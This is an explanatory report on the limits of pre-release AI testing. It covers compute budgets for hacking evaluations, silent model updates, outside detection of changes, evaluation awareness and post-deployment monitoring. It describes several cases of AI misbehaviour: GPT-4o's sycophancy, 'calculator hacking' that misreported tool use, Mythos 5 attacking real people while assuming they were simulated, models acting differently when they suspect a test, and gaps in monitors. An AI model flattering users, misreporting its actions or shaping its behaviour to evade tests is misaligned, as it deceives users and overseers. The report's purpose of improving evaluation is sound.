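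The budget also changes estimates of a model's time horizon. AISI defined this as the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter threshold than METR's. For the most capable models on its shorter hacking tasks, AISI estimated a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The weights were the same at both budgets, so the sevenfold increase came from allowing 20 times as many tokens.

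The measured speed of progress also depends on the token limit. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI estimated, from tests with 2.5 million tokens per task, that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. When AISI re-estimated the trend at 50 million tokens, for models from the past year, it was about 60% steeper. A developer who uses the small-budget trend to predict when a model will reach a dangerous level could therefore predict too late a date.

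### Where extra tokens help less

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and hundreds of times as many tokens barely raised them. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. A model answering a medical question can't check its answer this way.

Comparing attempts with and without feedback gives some support to this explanation. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing the model to submit further answers raised success by 25 points when it learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when it did not. Feedback also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, but less. On the other three benchmarks, the difference was not statistically significant. Feedback therefore seems to matter, but it doesn't explain all the variation between tasks.

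It is risky to apply the hacking results to other dangers, because feedback may be slower. A hacker learns within seconds whether an attack has worked, but someone trying to grow a virus may wait days for an unclear result, and more tokens won't shorten the wait. It is not yet known whether a larger budget would help with the planning stages of such work.

McFadyen and colleagues scored a model on the best answer it submitted in an attempt, even if it later replaced that answer with a worse one. A user without an answer key would sometimes end up with the worse answer. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench.

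Newer models usually gain more from a large computing budget than older ones, but not on every task. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Testers therefore need to rerun the old tasks on a new model, since it may not be able to do everything the old one could.

### How falling prices date a test

A score from a test with a small computing budget can be too low on the day of release, because some users will spend more than the tester did. It can also become less accurate over time, even if the model doesn't change, because tokens get cheaper and users can buy more of them.

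To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose a model completes 40% of a set of tasks at a certain cost per attempt, its success rate rises by 4 percentage points each time the number of tokens doubles, and the price of a token halves every six months.

| Months after release | Price of a token | Tokens for the same money | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 times | 40% |
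| 6 | 50% | 2 times | 44% |
| 12 | 25% | 4 times | 48% |
| 18 | 12.5% | 8 times | 52% |

After 18 months the price has halved three times, so a fixed sum buys 2³ = 8 times as many tokens. At 4 points per doubling, these three doublings raise the success rate by 3 × 4 = 12 points. In general, the gain is the number of points per doubling multiplied by the number of times the price has halved. The rule can hold only over a limited range, since the success rate can't exceed 100%.

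A gain of four points per doubling is near the top of what McFadyen and colleagues' averages imply. Those averages work out to gains per doubling of about 3.5 points on FrontierMath, about 1.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, and almost nothing on HealthBench.

Some measured price declines are slower than a halving every six months. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimated that token prices halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. At 4 points per doubling, the gain after 18 months would be about 5.5 points for the cheapest class and 3.9 points for the middle class, instead of 12.

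Market averages may also overstate how quickly a particular model gets cheaper. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* notes that developers tend not to change the prices of their older closed models. If a model's price doesn't change, a fixed sum buys the same number of tokens as before. The illustration fits open-weight models better, because anyone can run them on newer, cheaper hardware.

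Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* observes that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls rapidly. Part of that fall comes from new models that do the same work with fewer calculations, and someone who keeps using an old model doesn't benefit from that part. An ability that is too expensive to use to be a concern today may soon be cheap in another model, which will need its own test.

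### Whether one larger test would be enough

A developer might try to avoid repeated testing by spending more on testing before release. In the illustration, a tester who gave the model eight times as many tokens before release would have seen the 52% score then. To cover three years of prices halving every six months, the tester would need 2⁶ = 64 times as many tokens as a user can afford today. That would be expensive for a long hacking task, but a developer could afford it for a few important tests.

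A tester can check whether a larger budget would raise a model's score by drawing a capability curve, which plots the score against the number of tokens the model may use. If the curve flattens before the budget cap, cheaper tokens alone should add little, so a fall in prices alone is no reason to repeat the test. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

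McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined on the shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, and all six models on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million. They counted a model as still improving if its final doubling of tokens implied a gain of at least 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens.

That standard is sensitive to chance. Each model made 355 attempts at the hacking tasks, so a second success in the final doubling would be enough to change its curve from flat to rising. The agreement among all ten models is stronger evidence than any single curve.

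Gains tend to shrink as budgets grow. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All kept finding better solutions, but the gain from each tenfold increase in budget peaked early and then shrank. At the largest budgets, one long attempt no longer improved faster than repeated fresh attempts would have. Redwood Research likewise expects returns to level off for any given model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time, so a budget that was ample for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

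Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that early reasoning models stopped improving once they used more computing power per task than they had used in training. Some recent models keep improving well beyond that point, and Tillman suspects that in many cases there is no absolute limit. This is hard to check because outsiders rarely know how much computing power a developer used per task in training. If Tillman is right, a developer could not remove the need for retesting by choosing a very large budget, because an even larger one could still improve the results.

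A flat curve can also mislead, because it describes a model in only one setup. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, at least 92% of unsuccessful attempts ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, and few ran out of tokens. A larger budget in the same setup would have changed little, but a scaffold that pushed the model towards new ideas might have made the extra tokens useful.

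The budget an agent expects may also affect its strategy. In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) compares this to a person who plans differently for a day's work than for a week's. An agent's score 5 million tokens into a 50-million-token attempt may therefore differ from its score when it knows from the start that it has only 5 million. METR says the size of this effect is unclear.

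AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the number of tokens testers need to allow before a low score is meaningful evidence that a model lacks an ability. Testers would raise the budget until the range of tasks the model can solve stops growing. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solvable only if a model solved it in at least two separate attempts, which excludes most lucky successes.

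Such a budget would still apply only to one model, one scaffold and one set of tasks. A curve can also flatten for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it seemed unable to get further, while the company's much stronger Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the attack. The test may have had few harder steps left for Mythos Preview, so the flat curve is little help in predicting how the model would do on a longer attack.

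Testers may be able to learn some of this from runs with smaller budgets. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues could distinguish one generation of AI models from the next by fitting a statistical model to just 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens. The full test used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model could solve. Those tasks matter most when deciding whether to release a model, so they conclude that testers will have to keep raising their budgets.

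Time is an obstacle as well as cost. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, some tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens, while rapid releases leave less time for testing. AISI built a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough, and in trials it saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs. The tool can't shorten a single long run, however. It also must not stop too early when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because one rare success may be what the tester is looking for.

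Testing with a larger budget before release is worthwhile and can keep the result useful for longer. But it can't show how a model will perform with a better scaffold or further training, and for many hacking tasks nobody has yet found the budget at which the score stops rising. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML conference, Brown proposed that developers' safety policies account for realistic use with large budgets and that testers publish curves of score against budget instead of single scores. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of benchmark results and found that 42 gave no token limit, so readers can't work out how much a larger budget might change those scores.

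## How developers change a model after it has been tested

After releasing a model, developers train it further, rewrite its instructions, adjust its filters and move it to different hardware, often without changing the name that customers see. A release test measures the system as it was on the day of the test, so the result may stop applying after such a change, even if users keep the same scaffold and computing budget.

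### Changes at each layer

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts these changes by where they occur. Some alter the model's weights, while others affect the system around the model, including its instructions, filters, tools and routing. A company's chatbot can also differ from its API, the programming interface through which other software sends requests to the model. Abraham and Bucknall call a change silent if it materially affects users' experience and the company does not publicly disclose it.

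A company can also change a model without further training by storing its weights at lower numerical precision. A 4-bit weight takes a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one, which makes the model cheaper to run, but the rounding can make its answers worse. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven companies that host models for customers, and only Together AI published the precision it used for each model. It serves OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq serves the same model at a precision it does not disclose. Testers therefore can't assume that a result from one host holds at the other.

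Small edits to a model's instructions can also affect its performance. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic told the model in Claude Code to limit its text between tool uses to 25 words and, for most tasks, its final response to 100 words. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. While investigating user complaints, the company removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the new instruction on 20 April.

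The same investigation found two earlier causes. In March, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the product respond faster. Later that month, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's record of its own reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Neither change affected the API. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation. Anthropic's own tests also did not initially reproduce the problems.

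Changes to routing and hardware can unintentionally degrade a model. InfoQ (2025) reported that three infrastructure bugs had worsened Claude's answers in August and early September 2025, and noted that running one service on three hardware platforms is difficult. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at their peak, yet went unnoticed for weeks.

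Filters can differ between services that offer the same model. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so a test for harmful answers may give different results on the two. Developers can also add tools such as web search or code execution to a chatbot after release, which can make it more capable.

Results from a chatbot are also hard to apply to the API. Seven of the AI developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied offer both, and none discloses which dated version of its model the chatbot uses. A regulator who sees a problem in the chatbot therefore can't tell whether it also affects businesses that use the API.

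### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The update had made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

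The sycophancy came from the model's training. OpenAI has the model write answers and rates them using several signals, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe. It then adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed the use of memory and included more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users sometimes give agreeable answers higher ratings.

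The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of abilities and behaviour before launch. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and chose to rely on the favourable results.

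The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it relied partly on the same kind of user ratings that the update had added to the training, and a flattering answer can earn a good rating. OpenAI needed a new test, since the update had already done well on the existing ones and running them again after launch would not have helped.

Users soon noticed the change. One pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT celebrated hunger in its reply, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. The change could have affected many people, because 500 million were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

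OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as intended. That night the company edited the model's instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. Afterwards it promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the measurements look good, and to announce even small updates.

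### The later version of Mythos Preview

An update can also make a model more dangerous. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview before its release and later ran a newer version on its two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. AISI reports that the newer version completed The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete the second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

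AISI concludes that a later version of a model can meaningfully change estimates of what AI can do, without a new model release. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, because 3 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But one success shows that the model can complete the attack. The result covers small, undefended networks. AISI does not say what Anthropic changed between the two versions, so it is unclear how much additional training, if any, such a jump requires.

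### Matching the served model to the tested one

Outsiders can use a published safety test only if they know which version of the model it describes. Abraham and Bucknall checked whether nine developers with public APIs make this possible: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their scorecard has 29 questions, such as whether a customer can choose a version that will not change and whether the developer repeats and republishes its safety tests after an update. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44%. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8.

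| What the developer provides | Developers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Version numbers or dates in model names | 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can select | 5 |
| A list showing which snapshot each general name refers to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to match the served model to the tested one | 0 |

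Most of these developers publish substantial test results but don't specify which results apply to the models customers receive. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not explain which apply to "gpt-5-2025-08-07", a snapshot offered through the API.

Anthropic came closest to linking its test results to the model it released, stating that it had tested the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. However, some of the scores for dangerous abilities were the highest among several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to look for danger, but those scores do not describe the released version specifically. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the API serves the tested snapshot with the same instructions and filters.

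A developer can replace a model without changing its name. DeepSeek has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and the name covered ten successive releases in 19 months. DeepSeek listed them in its public release notes, so a careful customer could follow the changes. But a program that requested "deepseek-chat" would have switched models with each new release, and a test result recorded under that name needs a date to show which release was tested.

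Fixed versions are technically feasible. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each version by a content hash, a short code calculated from its files that changes if even a small part of a file changes. Replicate also keeps older versions available, so a tester can record the code and later request the same version. Abraham and Bucknall infer that no fundamental technical limit prevents other hosts from doing the same. For a commercial chatbot, though, the code would have to cover the instructions, filters and routing as well as the weights, and outsiders would still have to trust the company to run the version it names.

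The scorecard measures only what developers disclose publicly, so a company with excellent internal records could still score badly. One person did all the scoring, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently. Abraham and Bucknall also propose triggers for disclosure and retesting, and find that the terms of service of six of the nine developers could restrict independent benchmarking.

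### Detecting changes from outside

Outsiders who can't rely on developers to disclose changes can test for them. The simplest method is to ask a model the same questions regularly and compare the scores. But, as in comparisons of scaffolds, scores vary by chance even if nothing has changed.

Suppose a model answers 90% of prompts correctly before an update and 87% afterwards, a drop similar in size to the one Anthropic found in Claude Code. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop, known as 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of prompts needed in each sample, one before the update and one after, is approximately:

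n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much individual results vary by chance, and 0.03 is the drop to detect. Because the formula divides by the square of the drop, detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts.

The formula assumes that the two samples are independent. A tester who asks the same questions both times can compare the answers one by one and may need fewer questions. For example, if only 5% of the answers switched between right and wrong, about 430 questions would be enough to detect the same 3-point drop.

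Daily testing usually relies on much smaller samples. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) describe a public benchmark of about 100 everyday tasks, such as naming a bird from a photograph, decoding a word or finding a route on a transit map. They run it on models from seven companies, testing most of the models daily, and a complete run costs about $50. By the formula above, a test with 105 independent prompts would reliably detect a fall from 90% only if the score dropped to about 76% or lower.

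Over two weeks in August 2026, the models' scores changed enough from day to day to alter their ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on some days and lost to it on others. No model steadily improved or declined. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues take the fluctuations as a sign that models may both improve and get worse after release, but the test was so small that chance could also explain them.

In an earlier trial, GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score, almost 75%, on 26 July and did worse the next day. On 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that the drop and the change may be connected. The timing fits, but an unusually high score is often followed by a lower one even when the model has not changed.

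Larger changes take far fewer prompts to detect. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. By the same formula, about 28 prompts in each sample would be enough to detect that fall. However, the study compared two openly different versions of GPT-4, so it is not evidence that a fixed snapshot changed.

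Daily testing also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, 365 daily tests of an unchanged model produce about 365 × 0.05 ≈ 18 of them a year. A tester could use a stricter level of 0.05 / 365, or about 0.014%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5% or less. But detecting the drop from 90% to 87% would then take about 4,900 prompts per sample instead of 1,770. The tester could instead act only after alarms on two consecutive days. If the daily results were independent, this would reduce false alarms to about one a year (365 × 0.05² ≈ 0.9), but a real drop would trigger alarms on both of two given days only 64% of the time.

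#### More sensitive comparisons

Testers can get more information from each request by looking at probabilities instead of correct answers. Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could choose. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used these to build a test that sends just the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. It works as follows:

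1. Send the request many times in an earlier period and again in a later one.
2. Average each token's log probability within each period.
3. Calculate the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences into a single number.
4. Mix the results from both periods, split them at random into two groups, and calculate the same number. Repeat this many times.
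5. Count how often a random split gives a difference at least as large as the real one. If this happens in fewer than 5% of splits, for example, conclude that the model or its surroundings have changed.

In laboratory tests on small open-weight models, the method could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. Using it to check one model every hour would cost an estimated $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for a test that used 100 algebra questions.

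Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. To limit false alarms, they counted a change only if it was far outside the endpoint's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none among OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply. The method works only on endpoints that return log probabilities, which were just 23% of those they could contact through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers.

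The 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues describes a method for detecting changes to a model using only its answers. At the lowest randomness setting, a model usually begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time. For some prompts, however, two tokens are almost tied, and the model may start with either. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie. The researchers find these prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. They then record 50 answers to each prompt as a baseline and later compare three new answers with it.

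Using several prompts reduces false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same one three times in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%. With five such prompts, the chance that this happens on all of them is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

One study followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model. Most of the others had no public record to check against.

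Testers can compare a provider's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model only if they have access to its weights, as they do with open-weight models. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. The tester scores the provider's answer and a set of answers from the trusted copy, then notes where the provider's answer ranks among them. If the provider is running the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any rank, so an uneven spread of ranks over many prompts is evidence of a difference. Zhu and colleagues found that the method could detect lower precision, harmful fine-tuning and the substitution of another model. Its requests are also hard to recognise as tests, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to behave well only when someone is checking.

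These methods can detect that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters for safety. New hardware can shift the probabilities slightly without making the model more dangerous. A company could also remove a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons without changing the reply to "x". A cheap daily check is therefore useful mainly for deciding when to run a fuller test. If it detects no change, that is weak evidence that the safeguards are still in place.

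### Systems that learn during use

Everything above assumes that a model stays fixed between updates. A system that adjusts its own weights as people use it would have no fixed version. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, examines how this would affect testing.

A chatbot that remembers a user's name or looks up a document is reading stored text, and its weights stay the same. Deleting a harmful document therefore removes it from future answers. If a system has absorbed harmful material into its weights, nobody knows how to remove it reliably. But stored memories can still affect behaviour. OpenAI found cases in which a user's saved memories made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse.

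The essay uses an imaginary coding assistant to show how a release test would go out of date. As security researchers discuss software flaws with it, the assistant gradually gets better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses their requests, and most have legitimate reasons for asking. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it may refuse less often, including when an attacker asks. Both changes can happen without anyone attacking the system or deciding to update it.

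The second change resembles what happened to GPT-4o, where training on users' approval made the model too agreeable. In that case, OpenAI could compare two versions, find the faulty update and restore the earlier version. With continuous learning, a developer could save copies at intervals, but it would need to work out when the behaviour had gone wrong, and restoring an earlier copy would also erase anything useful the system had learned since.

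Oxford AIGI suggests limiting how far a system may move from its tested state and re-evaluating it automatically if it goes further. Other proposals are to log what the system learns, to separate the parts responsible for safe behaviour from those that keep learning, and to replace one-time approval with continuous certification. Researchers might also check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each round of learning, though current methods for studying those mechanisms assume a fixed model. Oxford AIGI describes none of these ideas as fully developed, and in January 2026 it thought continuous learning at scale in the most advanced models was still some way off.

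A system that is tested frequently might learn from the tests and come to behave more cautiously whenever it recognises one. A tester could avoid this by testing a copy with its learning switched off. The result would be accurate for the copy, but it would apply to the live system only until further learning had changed that system significantly.

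## What real use shows that tests before release miss

Tests and real use can give different results even if nobody changes the model. Some failures are too rare to appear in a test. Users also do things that no tester thought of, and a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test.

### Rare failures

Suppose testers run a model through 10,000 conversations and see no failures. If the model fails in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. This chance is below 5% when p is above about 0.0003, so the testers can rule out higher failure rates with 95% confidence. The model could still fail in up to about 3 of every 10,000 conversations. In a service that handles 10 million conversations a day, that would be up to about 3,000 failures a day.

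The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show this. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate still possible after a test with no failures is 3 divided by the number of trials. The same rule gives the number of trials testers need for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

| Failure rate | Failures a day in 10 million conversations | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
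| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 50 | 600,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 30 million |

These figures assume that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones and that the testers notice every failure. Testers often choose difficult or hostile prompts instead, because these bring out failures sooner, but the results then don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. If the testers notice only half the failures, they need twice as many trials.

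How much a rare failure matters depends on the harm it causes. A failure that happens 3,000 times a day is an emergency if the replies encourage self-harm, but only a nuisance if they get recipes slightly wrong.

### Uses and behaviour that nobody expected

Tests before release can miss misbehaviour that nobody thought to measure. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, a behaviour the company was not yet tracking. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls this "calculator hacking" and reports that it was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI researchers found in ChatGPT across several GPT-5 releases.

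Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of them Google employees, note in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that real health questions often differ dramatically from those in academic test sets. People also change their prompts and expectations as they get used to a model. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied considerably while a single model was in use. For the typical category, this variation was larger than the difference between one model and the next. OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during these periods, so changes in users' habits may explain only part of the variation.

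Long tasks are especially hard to reproduce in a test. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's behaviour before letting its staff use the model widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored use inside the company. It concludes that tests before deployment remain necessary but should not be the main means of control.

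### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it to classify each as coming from a test or from real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

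A model can also suggest, without being asked, that it might be in a test. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic used tools that read Mythos 5.2's internal signals to look for such changes. In 43% of Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, a judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But the forum writer cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

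In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in tests than in comparable real use, although one might expect models to behave better when they think they are being watched. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference to its score, but telling it the test's purpose changed the score greatly, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real use were also those that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

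A bad result in a test may therefore overstate the problem, but testers can't dismiss it. AISI investigated a case in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people during a hacking test and often reasoned, without good grounds, that they were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes the situation is simulated.

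Repeating an artificial test doesn't solve this problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 1% of real situations but in only 0.1% of situations it thinks are tests. A thousand trials will give a result near 0.1%, and a million will give one even closer. More trials reduce the error due to chance, but they still measure only how the model behaves in tests.

Test recognition can also distort comparisons over time. If an updated model recognises a test more often than its predecessor did, its score may rise or fall even though its behaviour in real use has stayed the same. A developer that runs the same artificial test every month could therefore see a trend that does not occur in real use.

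### How monitoring works

Monitoring avoids some of these problems because it examines what the model did for actual users. The developer can estimate how common a failure is from a random sample of conversations. If a failure occurs in 3 of every 10,000 conversations, a sample of a million should contain about 300 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 11%. But to stop individual incidents, the developer has to scan all the traffic.

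A search of transcripts can easily miss relevant ones. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. In August, while gathering material for METR, the company found a fourth case in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Most of these came from tests and training rather than customers, but the method would be much the same for customer traffic.

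No team can read that many transcripts, so software classifies them first. Anthropic's first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. A second scan, using Claude, reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

A single classifier produces too many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 3,000 of 10 million conversations contain a failure, and a classifier flags 90% of the failures and 1% of everything else. It would flag 2,700 failures and about 100,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than 3% of the flags would be correct. If a second classifier with the same accuracy checked the flagged conversations and made its errors independently, it would keep 2,430 failures and about 1,000 harmless conversations. About 71% of the remaining flags would be correct,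 but together the classifiers would miss 570 failures.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several such layers for the company's internal use of its models. First, small detectors called probes read a model's internal signals. A second model then reviews what the agent did, an investigative agent looks further, and an automated investigation follows. People respond at the end.

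Human reviewers decide whether a flagged case is a real failure and how serious it is. They can also estimate how many failures the software misses by reading a random sample of the conversations it did not flag. OpenAI's checks on its internal monitors include tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current traffic.

The developer then groups similar cases, because hundreds of strange uses of a browser reveal a recurring behaviour that would look like a glitch in a single case. Once reviewers recognise a new kind of failure, they can write a fixed definition of it, have the software count it, and compare the rate between models or from week to week.

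The last step is to correct the model or its safeguards. The developer might train the model further, change its instructions, add a filter, block an account or restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. OpenAI also paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents. It turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, since each action can look acceptable on its own. It found that improving the model's results on these tests also made it safer in use. After a correction, the developer should count the failures again, using the same definition, to check that it worked.

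### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can also use real conversations to test a model before release. Williams and colleagues developed a method for this, which they call deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
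4. Count how often each known kind occurs, and use the rate as a forecast for the new model.
5. After release, count again in real traffic and compare the result with the forecast.

Researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases. A separate model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had improved the method after the model's release. For the earlier models, they made them in retrospect.

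OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, for example, the forecast might have been 15 or about 7. When a kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

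The simulation was also hard for the models to distinguish from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests and 5.4% of the real ones.

The method did less well against a simpler forecast, which assumes that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one did. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories but no more accurate overall, partly because many rates had hardly changed. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation is therefore most useful for spotting changes, which matter most in a decision about release.

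The largest error was for calculator hacking. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which they expect they can fix. They estimate that without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

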